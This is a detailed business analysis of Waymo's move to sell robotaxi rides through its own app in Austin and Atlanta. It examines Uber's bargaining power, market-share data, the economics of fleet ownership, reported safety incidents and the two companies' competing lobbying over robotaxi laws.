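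Uber has presented the end of exclusivity as a gain because it could then bring other robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta. This fits its strategy of carrying many robotaxi companies, since it can now offer only Waymo in what are probably its two largest American robotaxi markets. If a software fault took Waymo's cars off the road for a week, Uber would have no other robotaxis to send there. Having several fleets in one city would give Uber a fallback, and it should also shorten waits for a robotaxi and put pressure on each supplier's price. Uber plans a similar arrangement in London, where it expects to carry both Wayve and the Chinese company Baidu.

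However, Uber will no longer be the only place to book a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. That exclusivity is worth more to Uber the more riders want a Waymo rather than just any car. Waymo gave the notice to end it, and there is no public sign that Uber had asked for that. The freedom to sign up other suppliers may prove valuable to Uber, but only if those suppliers have enough cars ready for both cities in 2028.

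### How small are robotaxis next to Uber?

Khosrowshahi told Anmuth that AVs were making "hundreds of thousands" of trips a week, while Uber was making about 300 million. He put the AV figure at less than 0.5 percent of Uber's overall volume.

The arithmetic is fine. Uber's 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter come to about 315 million a week, and 500,000 divided by 315 million is about 0.16 percent. Robotaxis would need to make about 1.5 million trips a week to reach 0.5 percent of the 300 million he used. (Most of the trips in question are not on Uber at all, since Waymo sells them itself. The percentage compares the size of a competitor with the size of Uber, and is not a share of Uber's own trips.)

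Uber's total is weak evidence about whether it is losing riders in San Francisco, because it covers the whole world and includes deliveries as well as rides. It counts motorcycle rides in Brazil, where Waymo has no cars, along with food and grocery orders. Deliveries are now nearly as big as rides by gross bookings, the total that customers pay through the app. Szumski puts the gap at under $1 billion for the quarter.

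A fairer comparison would use Uber's rides in the American cities where Waymo operates. Uber doesn't publish that number, so the table below gives a rough guess. It assumes that half of Uber's trips are rides, that a quarter of those rides are in the United States, and that 30 percent of the American rides are in Uber's top 20 cities. The first two figures are guesses. The third is based on the August call, when Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that the top 20 cities bring in 30 percent of its US gross bookings. Using that figure for rides assumes that they are spread across cities in the same way as gross bookings.

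| What to compare with | Uber trips per week | 500,000 robotaxi trips as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All trips and deliveries, worldwide | 315 million | 0.16% |
| Rides only, worldwide | about 158 million | 0.3% |
| Rides in the United States | about 39 million | 1.3% |
| Rides in Uber's top 20 US cities | about 12 million | 4% |

If half of Uber's rides were American instead of a quarter, the last figure would be about 2 percent. Waymo's cities also don't exactly match Uber's top 20. But the true figure is likely a few percent, more than ten times the worldwide figure. It is almost certainly higher in San Francisco, which has more than a quarter of Waymo's cars.

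A few percent is large enough for the rate of growth to matter, though it isn't a crisis for Uber. Waymo's last doubling took about a year. If the next one takes as long, 4 percent will be about 8 percent by the end of 2027, just before Waymo's app is due to open in Austin and Atlanta. Khosrowshahi is probably right that robotaxis will spread more slowly than AI search, which has taken 20 percent of searches by the estimates he cited, but they could still become a serious competitor in the biggest cities.

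Krishnamurthy's figures are a better defence than the 0.5 percent. If the top 20 cities bring in only 30 percent of US gross bookings and 25 percent of profits, most of Uber's American business is in thousands of smaller cities and suburbs. Robotaxis may not reach those places for years, so human drivers will probably keep serving them whatever happens between Uber and Waymo. Uber also has more room to grow in thinly populated markets. Fewer than 10 percent of eligible people there had used it in the past 12 months, he said, compared with more than 50 percent in dense markets.

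Uber also has some evidence from cities where it already competes with Waymo's app. When Bernstein analyst Nikhil Devnani asked what happens to Uber's customers there, Khosrowshahi replied that Uber's trip growth in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had sped up between the first and second quarters of 2026, and that its "category position" in those cities was higher than a year before. If robotaxis were simply taking Uber's riders, growth should have slowed.

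There is another explanation for the two Californian cities, though. Krishnamurthy had said earlier in the call that Uber was putting its insurance savings back into the market, above all in California, where growth had clearly turned upward as a result. The football World Cup had also brought in extra American trips that quarter, and both the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas hosted matches. Phoenix is a cleaner test because it is outside California and hosted no matches, and Waymo's cars left Uber's app there in May. Faster growth in Phoenix suggests that Uber can grow alongside a popular robotaxi app, at least for now. But Khosrowshahi gave no growth rate for the city and didn't say whether the "category" in which Uber had gained ground includes Waymo.

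## The case that Uber loses bargaining power

Uber wants robotaxi companies to compete for places on its app, which will work only if there are enough companies. Some analysts and industry commentators think a few, Waymo above all, will control the supply of driverless cars and reach riders directly. Uber would then have to accept worse terms or buy its own cars.

Rubenfeld, in *How Uber’s AV Strategy Could Fail*, made this argument when Waymo gave 250,000 rides a week, about half as many as today. He assumed Waymo wouldn't stay on Uber in the long run, because it was building its own marketplace. Uber's other partners mostly trailed Waymo technically and needed huge sums before they could earn anything, and he expected most of them to fail. General Motors had already closed Cruise, its robotaxi company, and Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI. If the rest struggled too, he wrote, Uber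 might not have "any supply left to aggregate".

He was right about Waymo's ambitions, but Uber has done better with Baidu and Zoox than he expected. He thought Baidu was unlikely to be a long-term partner and could imagine Amazon giving up on Zoox. Zoox has since joined Uber's app, and Uber expects to offer rides in Baidu's cars in London.

*Uber's Growing Waymo Risk*, published in June 2025 by the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, raised the same worry and urged Uber to quickly split the market among many suppliers and speed up work on its own fleet. Uber has since set out to split the market this way, and it may also have to speed up work on its own fleet.

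### Why the number of suppliers matters

The theory comes largely from Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery. In *Aggregation Theory* (2015), he argued that the internet had moved power from companies that control supply to companies that have the customers. An aggregator with a good service attracts users, the users attract suppliers, and the added suppliers improve the service. Eventually, suppliers have to join on the aggregator's terms.

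Uber has the most bargaining power when riders don't care which supplier they get. Riders won't notice if one Uber driver in Austin quits over pay, but if Waymo took its cars off the app, Uber would lose every robotaxi it has in the city, and some riders would switch to Waymo.

Uber relies on the same theory. Donnelly's *Are AVs about to disrupt the disruptor?* quotes a paper that Uber gave investors in February 2026: "AVs will change how trips are supplied, but not how demand is aggregated." But in that paper Uber also assumes that supply will fragment and that the technology will become a commodity. The critics mostly accept Uber's logic but doubt that assumption. Supply has not fragmented yet in California, at least, where Waymo was providing every paid robotaxi ride in August 2026, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

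In a two-sided market, a company must attract two groups that need each other, here riders and cars. Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) shows that when people on one side use a single platform while the other side joins several, each platform becomes the only way to reach the people who use it. The platform can then charge the other side heavily for access to them. Armstrong calls this a "competitive bottleneck".

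Uber gets this kind of power over Waymo from riders who only open Uber, because Waymo can reach riders who have both apps without paying Uber. So Waymo's own app could weaken Uber's position in Austin even if most people there kept using Uber for most trips. Uber would keep the power it gets from riders who never install the Waymo app, and there may be many of them, since Uber can take them to many more places.

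Travel websites show the difference that concentrated supply can make. They sell rooms for a great many hotels, including thousands of independents that few travellers have heard of, whereas four airlines known to nearly every traveller dominate domestic flights in the United States. Expedia earned about 80 percent of its 2023 revenue from lodging and about 3 percent from air travel, according to its annual report. Delta stopped paying travel agents a standard commission in 2002, and its U.S. rivals followed that year. They could do this partly because travellers had begun to book on the airlines' own websites.

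Besides concentration, another cause is that hotel rooms differ more than airline seats do, so a site that helps people choose between them does more to earn its commission. The airlines also kept selling through booking sites. American Airlines and Expedia stopped working together at the start of 2011 over a dispute about terms, but they had a new deal by April. If robotaxis follow this pattern, Waymo will stay on other companies' apps but pay them less.

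### Morningstar's view

Martin Szumski, the Morningstar analyst who follows Uber, holds a milder version of this position. In a note published on November 4, 2026, he called asset-light partnerships "the most desirable form of AV exposure for Uber". But he wrote that Waymo has increasingly entered new American cities alone, which raises the odds that Uber will have to finance robotaxis itself and hold them on its balance sheet.

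Szumski put more weight on the cities that Waymo has opened without Uber than on the notice it gave in Austin and Atlanta, which seems right. Austin and Atlanta together have about 500 cars, and Uber expects to keep them on its platform until at least May 2028, though it loses its exclusivity when Waymo opens its own app there that January. In each new city that Waymo opens alone, Uber must find its robotaxis somewhere else, and many of the other developers can't afford to buy thousands of cars. Uber has more money than most of its partners, so it may have to pay for the cars itself. Banks, carmakers or fleet operators could pay instead, which Szumski's short note doesn't discuss.

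Uber's third-quarter revenue rose 10 percent, and its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation, rose 31 percent. Szumski kept his estimate of the shares' fair value at $76 and judged them fairly priced. He also kept Uber's "narrow moat" rating, which means Morningstar expects it to hold some advantage over competitors for years. But he rated the uncertainty around his estimate "very high", and wrote that doubts about how, and how fast, Uber will deploy robotaxis had tempered his optimism about its delivery business.

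### What Uber's $10 billion would buy

Uber already plans to spend a lot of its own money on autonomous vehicles. In May, Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) put its potential investment at up to $10 billion. Yildirim reported that by August, Khosrowshahi was telling investors that Uber expected "to commit over $10 billion of capital over the coming years". He also set a target of 28 cities by the end of 2028, up from seven at the time.

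Krishnamurthy described three uses for the money in February, according to Particle.news' *Uber Elevates Balaji Krishnamurthy to CFO as Q4 Strength Fuels AV Push* (2026). Uber would invest in companies that write driving software and support companies that build infrastructure, such as charging sites. It would also help carmakers produce robotaxis, either by buying shares in them or by signing offtake agreements, which are promises to buy a certain number of vehicles once they exist. An offtake agreement isn't yet spending, and Uber may never have to pay for the cars if the carmaker doesn't deliver them.

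Uber hasn't published how it would divide the $10 billion, so outsiders can't tell how many cars it would own. If it spent half the money on robotaxis at a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, it could buy 50,000, more than twelve times Waymo's fleet in November.

Owning cars would change Uber's business substantially. The table below uses invented figures to compare what Uber keeps from one robotaxi in a day, assuming an average fare of $15. In the first case, another company owns the car and Uber takes a 20 percent commission. In the second, Uber owns the car, pays a quarter of each fare to the company that makes the driving software, and spends $160 a day on the loan, depot, insurance and depreciation, however many rides the car gives.

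| Trips per day | Total fares | Uber keeps as an app | Uber keeps as the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $225 | $45 | $9 |
| 20 | $300 | $60 | $65 |
| 25 | $375 | $75 | $121 |

At 20 trips a day, Uber earns about as much from running the app as from owning the car. If trips fall by a quarter, its income falls by a quarter as an app but by 86 percent as an owner. Uber gains more as an owner when business is good, but even on an ordinary day an owner keeps only about 22 cents of each dollar of fares and has to invest $100,000 in the car.

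The car could also lose its value early. If better sensors come out in two years, or the company that supplies the software shuts down as Argo AI did, Uber could be left with an expensive electric car that can't drive itself. Uber has never had to worry much about what happens to its human drivers' cars.

Uber still has a good reason to take the risk. If it bought the cars, a small developer with decent software and no money for a fleet could join Uber, and each developer that did would make Waymo a little easier to replace. On this view, the $10 billion is partly the price of creating the many competing suppliers that Uber's strategy requires. Uber also may not plan to own the cars for long. Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah, its finance chief until February 2026, said that Uber would "lean in with our balance sheet early on" to establish what the fleets can earn, according to Platform Aeronaut's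 *Uber (UBER)* (2025). The words "early on" suggest that Uber hopes to prove the cars are profitable and then let other investors buy them.

Still, owning cars would make Uber a different kind of company. Thompson's *Defining Aggregators* (2017) distinguishes aggregators such as Uber, which bring in suppliers without owning what they supply, from those such as Netflix, which pay for their supply. A company can do well on either model, but Uber's investors bought shares in a company that doesn't own its supply.

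### What the share price shows

Uber's shares fell more than 4 percent on July 24, 2026, and closed below $66, as Popa reported the next day. Uber has roughly 2 billion shares, so the fall cut its market value by more than $5 billion.

That is over $10 million for each Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, far more than Uber could hope to earn from them. If the news caused the fall, investors must have been thinking about more than these two cities. Perhaps they took the notice as a sign that Waymo no longer needs Uber anywhere, or that Uber would have to spend more on its own fleet.

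One day's move can't show which of these they had in mind, or whether they were right. The *Financial Times* had reported the disputes and the internal talk of leaving Uber along with the 2028 plan, so the price reflects all three. A careful test would also subtract the whole market's move that day and check whether Lyft fell too. A 4 percent drop isn't rare for a company like Uber, even in a quiet week. Still, the fall suggests that many investors were surprised, and that few accepted Uber's argument that it would gain from being free to sign up other suppliers.

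### How much of the market has Waymo won?

Estimates of market share in San Francisco, where Waymo competes with Uber through its own app, differ widely. They come from companies that study samples of consumers. Earnest Analytics uses payment card spending, while YipitData uses receipts that the apps email to riders. The companies also define the market differently.

| Source | What it measures | Waymo | Uber | Lyft |
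|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest Analytics | Card spending in San Francisco, end of 2023 to early January 2025 | Over 14% by the end | 63% to under 55% | 35% to 31% |
| Donnelly | Rides that start and end inside Waymo's San Francisco zone, August 2023 to end of 2024 | 0% to about 22% | 66% to 55% | 34% to 22% |
| Bond, from YipitData | Gross bookings in the same zone, August 2023 to April 2025 | 0% to 27% | Not given here | Not given here |
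| Darth Sahara, from YipitData | Gross bookings in San Francisco, June 2026 | 15% | Not given here | Not given here |

Waymo's early growth was fast by any of these measures. Two years after its 2021 launch in San Francisco, Waymo had only about 1 percent of the city's ride-hailing spending. Less than a year and a half later, it had over 14 percent, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025). The figures for Waymo's own zone are higher because they leave out rides to places where Waymo didn't go, such as the airport (Donnelly, *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco*, 2025). The best-known version of the chart is in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm Bond.

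Waymo almost certainly hasn't lost nearly half its share since April 2025, though the last two rows seem to show that it has. Hubbard found in the state's count that Waymo gave 50 percent more rides in California in September 2026 than a year earlier. Its service area has also grown far beyond the city, and a smaller share of a much larger area can mean many more rides. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, warns that the territory behind YipitData's figures changed along with the service area.

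The June 2026 figures are therefore the best guide to Waymo's present size. YipitData put Waymo's share of gross bookings at 15 percent in San Francisco, 15 percent in Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, a little below recent highs of 16, 17 and 19 percent respectively. The dip in the two Californian cities is probably due to Waymo halting freeway trips that spring and not resuming them until the end of July. But growth has slowed too. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's weekly rides in California in September were only about 8 percent above their April peak.

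Waymo's share is much smaller across California as a whole, at between 5 and 6 percent. Uber and Lyft together provide about 25 to 27 million trips a month in the state, according to Donnelly, compared with 1.5 million for Waymo in September. This share doesn't account for the higher prices and busier streets that make San Francisco and Los Angeles so valuable to Uber.

### Did those rides come from Uber?

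Uber's share could have fallen even if it lost no rides. Suppose Uber and Lyft had kept all the rides they had in Waymo's San Francisco zone in August 2023, and every Waymo ride was additional. With Waymo at 22 percent of the larger market, Uber's share would have dropped from 66 to about 51 percent. Its actual share at the end of 2024 was 55 percent. These figures are consistent with Waymo mostly creating new demand, but also with Waymo taking many of Uber's riders while Uber took some of Lyft's.

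YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) is a better test because it follows the same people over time. It compares 268 established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who first used Waymo's app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by nearly the same percentage in both groups, 13.8 percent among those who used Waymo and 13.2 percent among those who didn't. The declines don't necessarily mean that Uber was shrinking, because a group picked for its past Uber use will always include people who later move away or ride less.

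The Waymo users' total rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, which supports Uber's view that robotaxis enlarge the market. But the sample is small, and the people in it chose to try Waymo. Some may have tried it because they needed more rides anyway, due to a new job or a broken car, and without Waymo those extra rides might have gone to Uber. YipitData describes the results as associations.

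The same figures look worse for Uber in terms of bargaining power. The people who took up Waymo had been making 18.6 Uber trips in six months, 72 percent more than people who didn't, so they were among Uber's best customers. Uber had about 82 percent of their rides before they tried Waymo and about 63 percent afterwards. Uber's share barely changed among people who never used Waymo. Even if Uber lost no trips to Waymo, many of its heaviest riders in these cities now often use a second app, and Waymo can reach them without Uber.

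Uber's drivers may also have lost work. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to the driver-data company Gridwise. That is a reason to doubt that all of Waymo's rides are new ones, but it doesn't prove that Waymo took rides from drivers, whose hours and pay also depend on how many other drivers are competing for the same requests.

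### Uber's growth and the optimists

Uber's strongest reply is that its business keeps growing. Uber (2026) told investors that ride bookings rose 18 to 20 percent year over year throughout 2025, and Szumski reports 18 percent for the third quarter of 2026. In February 2026, Khosrowshahi said bookings growth had sped up in San Francisco as well as in Austin and Atlanta (AllMind, *UBER Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2026).

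Uber also warns against treating San Francisco as a preview of the rest of the country, because the city's regulations and population are unusual, according to PYMNTS's *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides* (2026). In a statement reported by TTNews, Uber said New York, Boston and Chicago will need "several more years at minimum" to change their rules. Uber also said robotaxi companies don't serve less affluent places such as Oakland. These limits give Uber time, but Waymo has been steadily removing the ones it can. In August 2026, for example, California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area.

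All of this is good evidence that Uber isn't in trouble now, but much of it doesn't address the critics' concern, which is the terms Uber will get from its suppliers. An aggregator can sell more rides every year and still keep less of each fare, just as a travel site can sell more flights while earning very little from the airlines.

Some who make the case against Uber still expect it to do well. The Road to Autonomy, which sells advice to institutional investors, ranked Uber first among software platforms and gave it a bullish outlook in the same issue that warned of a growing Waymo risk. Rubenfeld also ended up "cautiously optimistic". He expects cheaper sensors and general-purpose AI models to help other developers catch up, and he doubts that riders will care much whether a car is 98 percent or 99.5 percent safer than a human driver. In that case, it would be enough for Uber if only a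 few of its partners survived.

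## Did disputes over service, safety and regulation drive the split?

A contest over bargaining power would explain why Waymo wants its own app in Austin and Atlanta. Mawakana gave a simpler reason, that riders who use Uber can't count on getting a Waymo. She didn't mention the two companies' quarrels, some of which took place in public. The main evidence for the others is the *Financial Times* report of July 24, 2026, which relied on unnamed people. Neither company seems to have publicly answered the other's complaints about service.

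### Routing, cleaning and bad weather

According to IT之家's summary of the report, the newspaper's sources said that Waymo was unhappy with how Uber routed and cleaned its cars, and that Uber said it was constrained in deploying them. Milwaukee Sun's *Waymo may end Uber robotaxi alliance, FT reports* includes a more specific complaint from Uber, that Waymo's cars suddenly became unavailable in bad weather. Both of Uber's complaints may refer to the same problem.

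Each company was complaining about the other's share of the work. Uber dispatches the cars and arranges the cleaning, while Waymo supplies the driving and presumably decides when conditions are too dangerous. Uber would understandably be annoyed that robotaxis become unavailable when it rains, because that is when more people want rides. But Waymo would be reckless to leave its cars out in a flood or an ice storm. New Jersey's pending robotaxi bill, *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), would require the state to write rules keeping driverless cars off the road in extreme weather and power outages. Without figures on how often Waymo withdrew its cars, or how dirty they were, outsiders can't tell which company had the better case.

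Waymo's own app would help with routing, because Waymo could decide where cars wait and which car to send for rides booked there. Cleaning would still depend on the depot, and Waymo could press for a new depot contractor without launching an app. So the cleaning complaint is a poor explanation for this move.

In May 2026, a group of Waymo cars got lost together in Atlanta, reportedly because Uber had planned their routes badly. If that is right, it is good evidence for Waymo's side, but IT之家 doesn't identify who blamed Uber. The allegation is also a little odd, because Waymo's software presumably chooses its own route, so a bad instruction from Uber seems more likely to send cars to the wrong place than to get them lost. Perhaps Uber sent empty cars to wait somewhere unsuitable and Waymo's software couldn't find a sensible way out, in which case both companies were partly at fault.

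### The school buses

The *Financial Times* reported that Uber had also complained about safety, in a letter about Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Drivers in Texas and Georgia generally have to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road.

The letter isn't public, but the problem is well documented. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. By late November, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled its software in December to fix the fault. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, opened its own investigation into the Austin incidents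 in January 2026. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that both agencies were also investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school. That collision happened in Santa Monica, California, where Waymo sells its own rides.

The school bus incidents were failures of Waymo's driving, so Uber can't have caused them. They gave Uber good reason to object, since anyone riding in an Austin Waymo when it passed a school bus would normally have booked the ride through Uber. But Waymo has chosen to change the arrangement, and the incidents could explain that decision only indirectly, for example if Uber's letter had soured the relationship.

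### What Uber's executives said in public

Uber also publicly criticised Waymo's driving in the spring of 2026. In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, posted a video on X of a Waymo overtaking a bus in the wrong lane and trying to squeeze between the bus and his vehicle. He called it scary, according to Begeek's *Waymo veut prendre ses distances avec Uber* (2026). On an earnings call in May, Khosrowshahi criticised how some robotaxis behave in school zones and emergencies, without naming Waymo. It is unusual for executives to publicly criticise a supplier whose cars their app is sending to customers.

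Regulators had similar concerns about emergencies. In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to autonomous vehicle companies about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of first responders. Morrison named no company, but Ride AI's *uber vs waymo fight* cites a TechCrunch investigation that had found at least six incidents in which officers had to move Waymo cars out of traffic themselves, including one during the response to a mass shooting.

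Waymo generally answers safety criticism by citing its crash record. Ride AI describes a study of 127 million autonomous miles in which Waymo estimated that its cars had avoided 359 crashes with injuries, compared with people driving in the same places and at the same times. The study doesn't really address Neppalli's or Khosrowshahi's criticism, because a car can crash less often than human drivers and still block an ambulance.

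Uber's executives also had a commercial reason to speak up. On May 8, Uber launched a policy campaign with a paper on how cities should introduce autonomous vehicles. The company told Axios that it wouldn't succeed with AVs in places like Chicago, Boston or New York unless it engaged with the "tough issues". In the paper, Uber (2026) concedes that AVs could mean less work for many drivers over the long run, and recommends a phased transition to its hybrid network. Reports of robotaxi problems make it easier to argue for introducing AVs slowly and keeping human drivers available.

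### New Jersey and the 85 percent rule

The sharpest conflict is over the law. In July 2026, *Wired* reported that an Uber lobbyist had circulated language for a New Jersey bill that would, for three years, require human drivers to complete 85 percent of the rides on any platform offering driverless service. eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) reports that the language isn't in the pending bill and that the state hasn't enacted it. The evidence for this proposal is stronger than the evidence for the complaints about routing and cleaning, because *Wired* obtained the documents.

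The rule would make a robotaxi-only app impossible, because a platform would need 85 rides with human drivers for every 15 driverless ones. To provide 1,500 driverless rides a day in New Jersey through its own app, Waymo would first have to recruit enough human drivers to provide another 8,500. Uber already has human drivers. If they provided 100,000 rides a day in the state (an invented figure), Uber could add more than 17,000 driverless rides before reaching the limit, far more than its partners could supply soon.

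So the rule would place almost no burden on Uber for three years, while Waymo would have to build a conventional ride-hailing company, stay out of the state or offer its cars through Uber or Lyft. Zoox, which has its own app, would have the same problem. An exemption for small services would make the rule less of a burden on them, but would also remove much of its benefit to Uber.

New Jersey's current bill is much better for Waymo than an earlier one. The version a Senate committee adopted on May 11 sets up a three-year pilot and would let a company remove the human safety driver after 50,000 test miles on New Jersey roads without a major incident for which its car was at fault. The state transportation department could then authorise the company to carry paying passengers. Waymo had objected to the earlier bill, which would have kept a driver aboard throughout the test period. Its lobbyist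 Matt Walsh said this would put the state "out of scope for Waymo in the next three years", according to *Hillsborough Lawmaker Introduces Bill to Establish Self-Driving Vehicle Pilot Program* by Andrew Zwicker, the state senator who sponsors the current bill.

The current version would also require cameras plus two other kinds of sensor. Waymo's cars already have these, but Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone and would have to add the other two. The Senate's budget committee had the bill in June, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026), and Ride AI expected a vote later in the year.

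Waymo has reportedly lobbied in its own interest too. The *Financial Times* reported that it favoured high licence fees for new robotaxi operators. IT之家 mentions this right after the New Jersey proposal, but that bill lets the transportation department set the application fee, and the claim fits Washington, D.C., better.

### The bill in Washington, D.C.

Companies can test autonomous vehicles in D.C. only with a person behind the wheel. The city's transportation department owed the council a study by fall 2022 on how to introduce driverless cars safely, but council members were still waiting for it in February 2026, when Waymo began spending heavily on local lobbying, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In May, Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill to allow driverless testing and paid rides. Waymo backed the bill and Uber opposed it.

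Uber argued that the bill would hand Waymo a de facto monopoly. Javi Correoso, Uber's US policy head, told a council roundtable in May that one robotaxi displaces roughly four human drivers, and he wanted the law to guarantee riders the option of "an Uber that's driven by a human". The Next Web reported this in *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*, drawing on *Wired* and on TechCrunch's July report about Uber's lobbying in the city. Waymo replied that it opposes laws that make one kind of network compulsory, not hybrid networks in principle.

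Uber's monopoly argument is partly right. AutoTechInsight listed a $1 million application fee and a $5 million permit fee in *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*. Together, the fees come to $30,000 per car for a fleet of 200 cars, but $300,000 per car for a newcomer with 20. Waymo can afford the fees, while many of the smaller developers Uber hopes to bring in can't. But Waymo's support for the bill doesn't show that it asked for the fees. It could be tolerating them because the bill opens a market.

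Waymo might have been the only robotaxi company in the city for a while, but it would not have had a "monopoly" on ride-hailing, because Uber and Lyft would still have offered rides with human drivers. Uber's proposed remedy would also have limited competition, by effectively reserving the sale of robotaxi rides for companies that already have a network of human drivers. Greg Rogers of the Innovation Majority Institute, a think tank, called it an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets rules written in its favor.

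The bill would have cost Waymo money too. It included a tax of 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). If Waymo's cars had driven empty as often as in California, the company would have paid nearly 30 cents for each mile with a passenger.

After a ten-hour hearing in July, Allen revised the bill. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) explains that the November 9 version would have capped each operator at 200 vehicles and given ride-hailing drivers the right to organise and bargain collectively. The cap would probably have hurt Waymo more than Uber, because an app that carried three robotaxi companies could have offered 600 cars, compared with Waymo's 200. Collective bargaining would mainly have burdened Uber and Lyft.

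The council's transportation committee voted the bill down on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The immediate result suits Uber better than Waymo, which had been building two service centres in the city. Uber didn't get its hybrid requirement, though, and it wasn't the only opponent, since labour groups had also pushed for delay. According to HCAMag's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, the *Financial Times* quoted Manny Pastreich, a union president, as saying that pressure from Uber and organised labour had helped slow the rollout of AVs. He added that his union wasn't counting on Uber's support to last.

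The companies are having a similar argument in Congress, where Waymo wants a faster route to fully driverless services and Uber wants a staggered rollout with human drivers. Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, more than double what it spent a year earlier and close to what Uber spent, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). National rules could matter a great deal to Waymo if they stopped states from requiring hybrid networks.

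### Which came first?

The disputes could have driven Waymo to sell rides in its own app, Waymo's plan could have caused the disputes, or both could result from the companies competing for the same riders. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Waymo and Uber announce the Austin and Atlanta deal |
| September 2025 | Waymo announces Nashville, with its own app first and Lyft's later |
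| October 2025 | NHTSA opens its school-bus investigation |
| February 2026 | Waymo steps up its lobbying in Washington, D.C. |
| April 2026 | Neppalli posts his video |
| May 2026 | Uber launches its policy campaign; the Phoenix arrangement ends; Waymo cars reportedly get lost in Atlanta |
| July 13, 2026 | Waymo and Uber testify on opposite sides in D.C. |
| July 24, 2026 | Waymo's notice about January 2028 becomes public |

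The disputes probably didn't cause the move on their own. Waymo plans to start selling rides itself in the first month that its contract reportedly allows. If that date was in the original 2024 deal, Waymo secured the option before Uber dispatched any cars in Austin. The contract isn't public, though, and the companies could have added the date later. Waymo had also been launching in new cities with its own app since the summer of 2025, well before most of the reported trouble. A bad year with Uber may have made Waymo keener to sell rides itself, but there is no sign that it was the original reason.

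The second explanation, that Waymo's plan caused the quarrels, accounts for at most some of Uber's tone. It depends on when Waymo notified Uber. Waymo had done so by July 24, but neither company has given the date. If the notice came early in the year, Neppalli's video and Khosrowshahi's remarks in May could have been reactions to Uber losing its exclusivity. But Khosrowshahi was rather warm about Waymo in August, after the plan was public. Uber had also been promoting hybrid networks since at least November 2025, and Waymo's cars would have passed those school buses regardless of the companies' relationship.

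Competition for riders explains more, and the best evidence comes from Washington and New Jersey. The companies share no robotaxi fleet in either place, so they have no dirty cars or missing robotaxis to argue about. They still fought, mainly over whether a robotaxi company may sell rides through an app that doesn't also offer human drivers. One of the *Financial Times*'s unnamed sources described the companies as "pursuing diverging objectives". Waymo wants riders to use its own app, while Khosrowshahi said on the podcast *Decoder* in May that "we want every safe robot driver on the platform", according to Jewish World Review.

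Competition alone can't explain the timing, because Waymo and Uber were already rivals when they signed the deal in 2024, after an ugly lawsuit. The main change since then is Waymo's size, which supports Mawakana's point about scale. Her account is probably true but incomplete, since it leaves out that Waymo also gains a stronger position against a competitor.

The disputes may matter more for what happens after May 2028, when the current contract ends. Waymo can open its own app without leaving Uber, as its deal with Lyft in Nashville shows. The service complaints would therefore better explain a full exit, which people at Waymo have reportedly discussed, than a second app. Waymo would be less likely to renew if it still thought Uber kept its cars dirty and routed them badly, or if it expected Uber to keep lobbying for laws against robotaxi-only apps. Uber would want better financial terms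 and cars that are more reliable in bad weather.

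## Does a robotaxi earn more in its own app or in Uber's?

Whether Waymo stays on Uber after May 2028 should depend heavily on how much its cars earn there. Neither company has published that figure, but a simple model shows which numbers matter most, and the public ones are good enough to rule out some answers.

### A day's income from one car

Most of a robotaxi's costs are the same whether it is busy or idle. Khosrowshahi told investors on Uber's August call that the Lucid cars Uber has ordered could cost $70,000 to $80,000 each. A $75,000 car that lasts five years loses about $41 of value a day, even when idle. That is $2.28 a trip at 18 trips a day and $1.47 at 28. Insurance and parking are mostly fixed too.

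So the owner's daily income depends mainly on three numbers:

income = trips × fare × (1 − commission) − costs

Waymo pays no commission in its own app, but its cars may make fewer trips there. Khosrowshahi said on the same call that cars launched on Uber often make "mid to high 20s, low 30s" in trips a day. Waymo's average seems to be lower, at about 18 trips per car per day, based on Bloomberg figures that Slashdot quoted in November (500,000 trips a week from roughly 4,000 cars).

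Suppose a car would make 28 trips a day through Uber and 18 through Waymo's app, at the same fare and with the same daily costs. The two earn the same when the commission, c, satisfies

28 × (1 − c) = 18

which gives a commission of about 36 percent. At a $15 fare, the owner would receive $270 a day either way. Uber is the better channel if it takes less than 36 percent, and Waymo's own app is better if Uber takes more.

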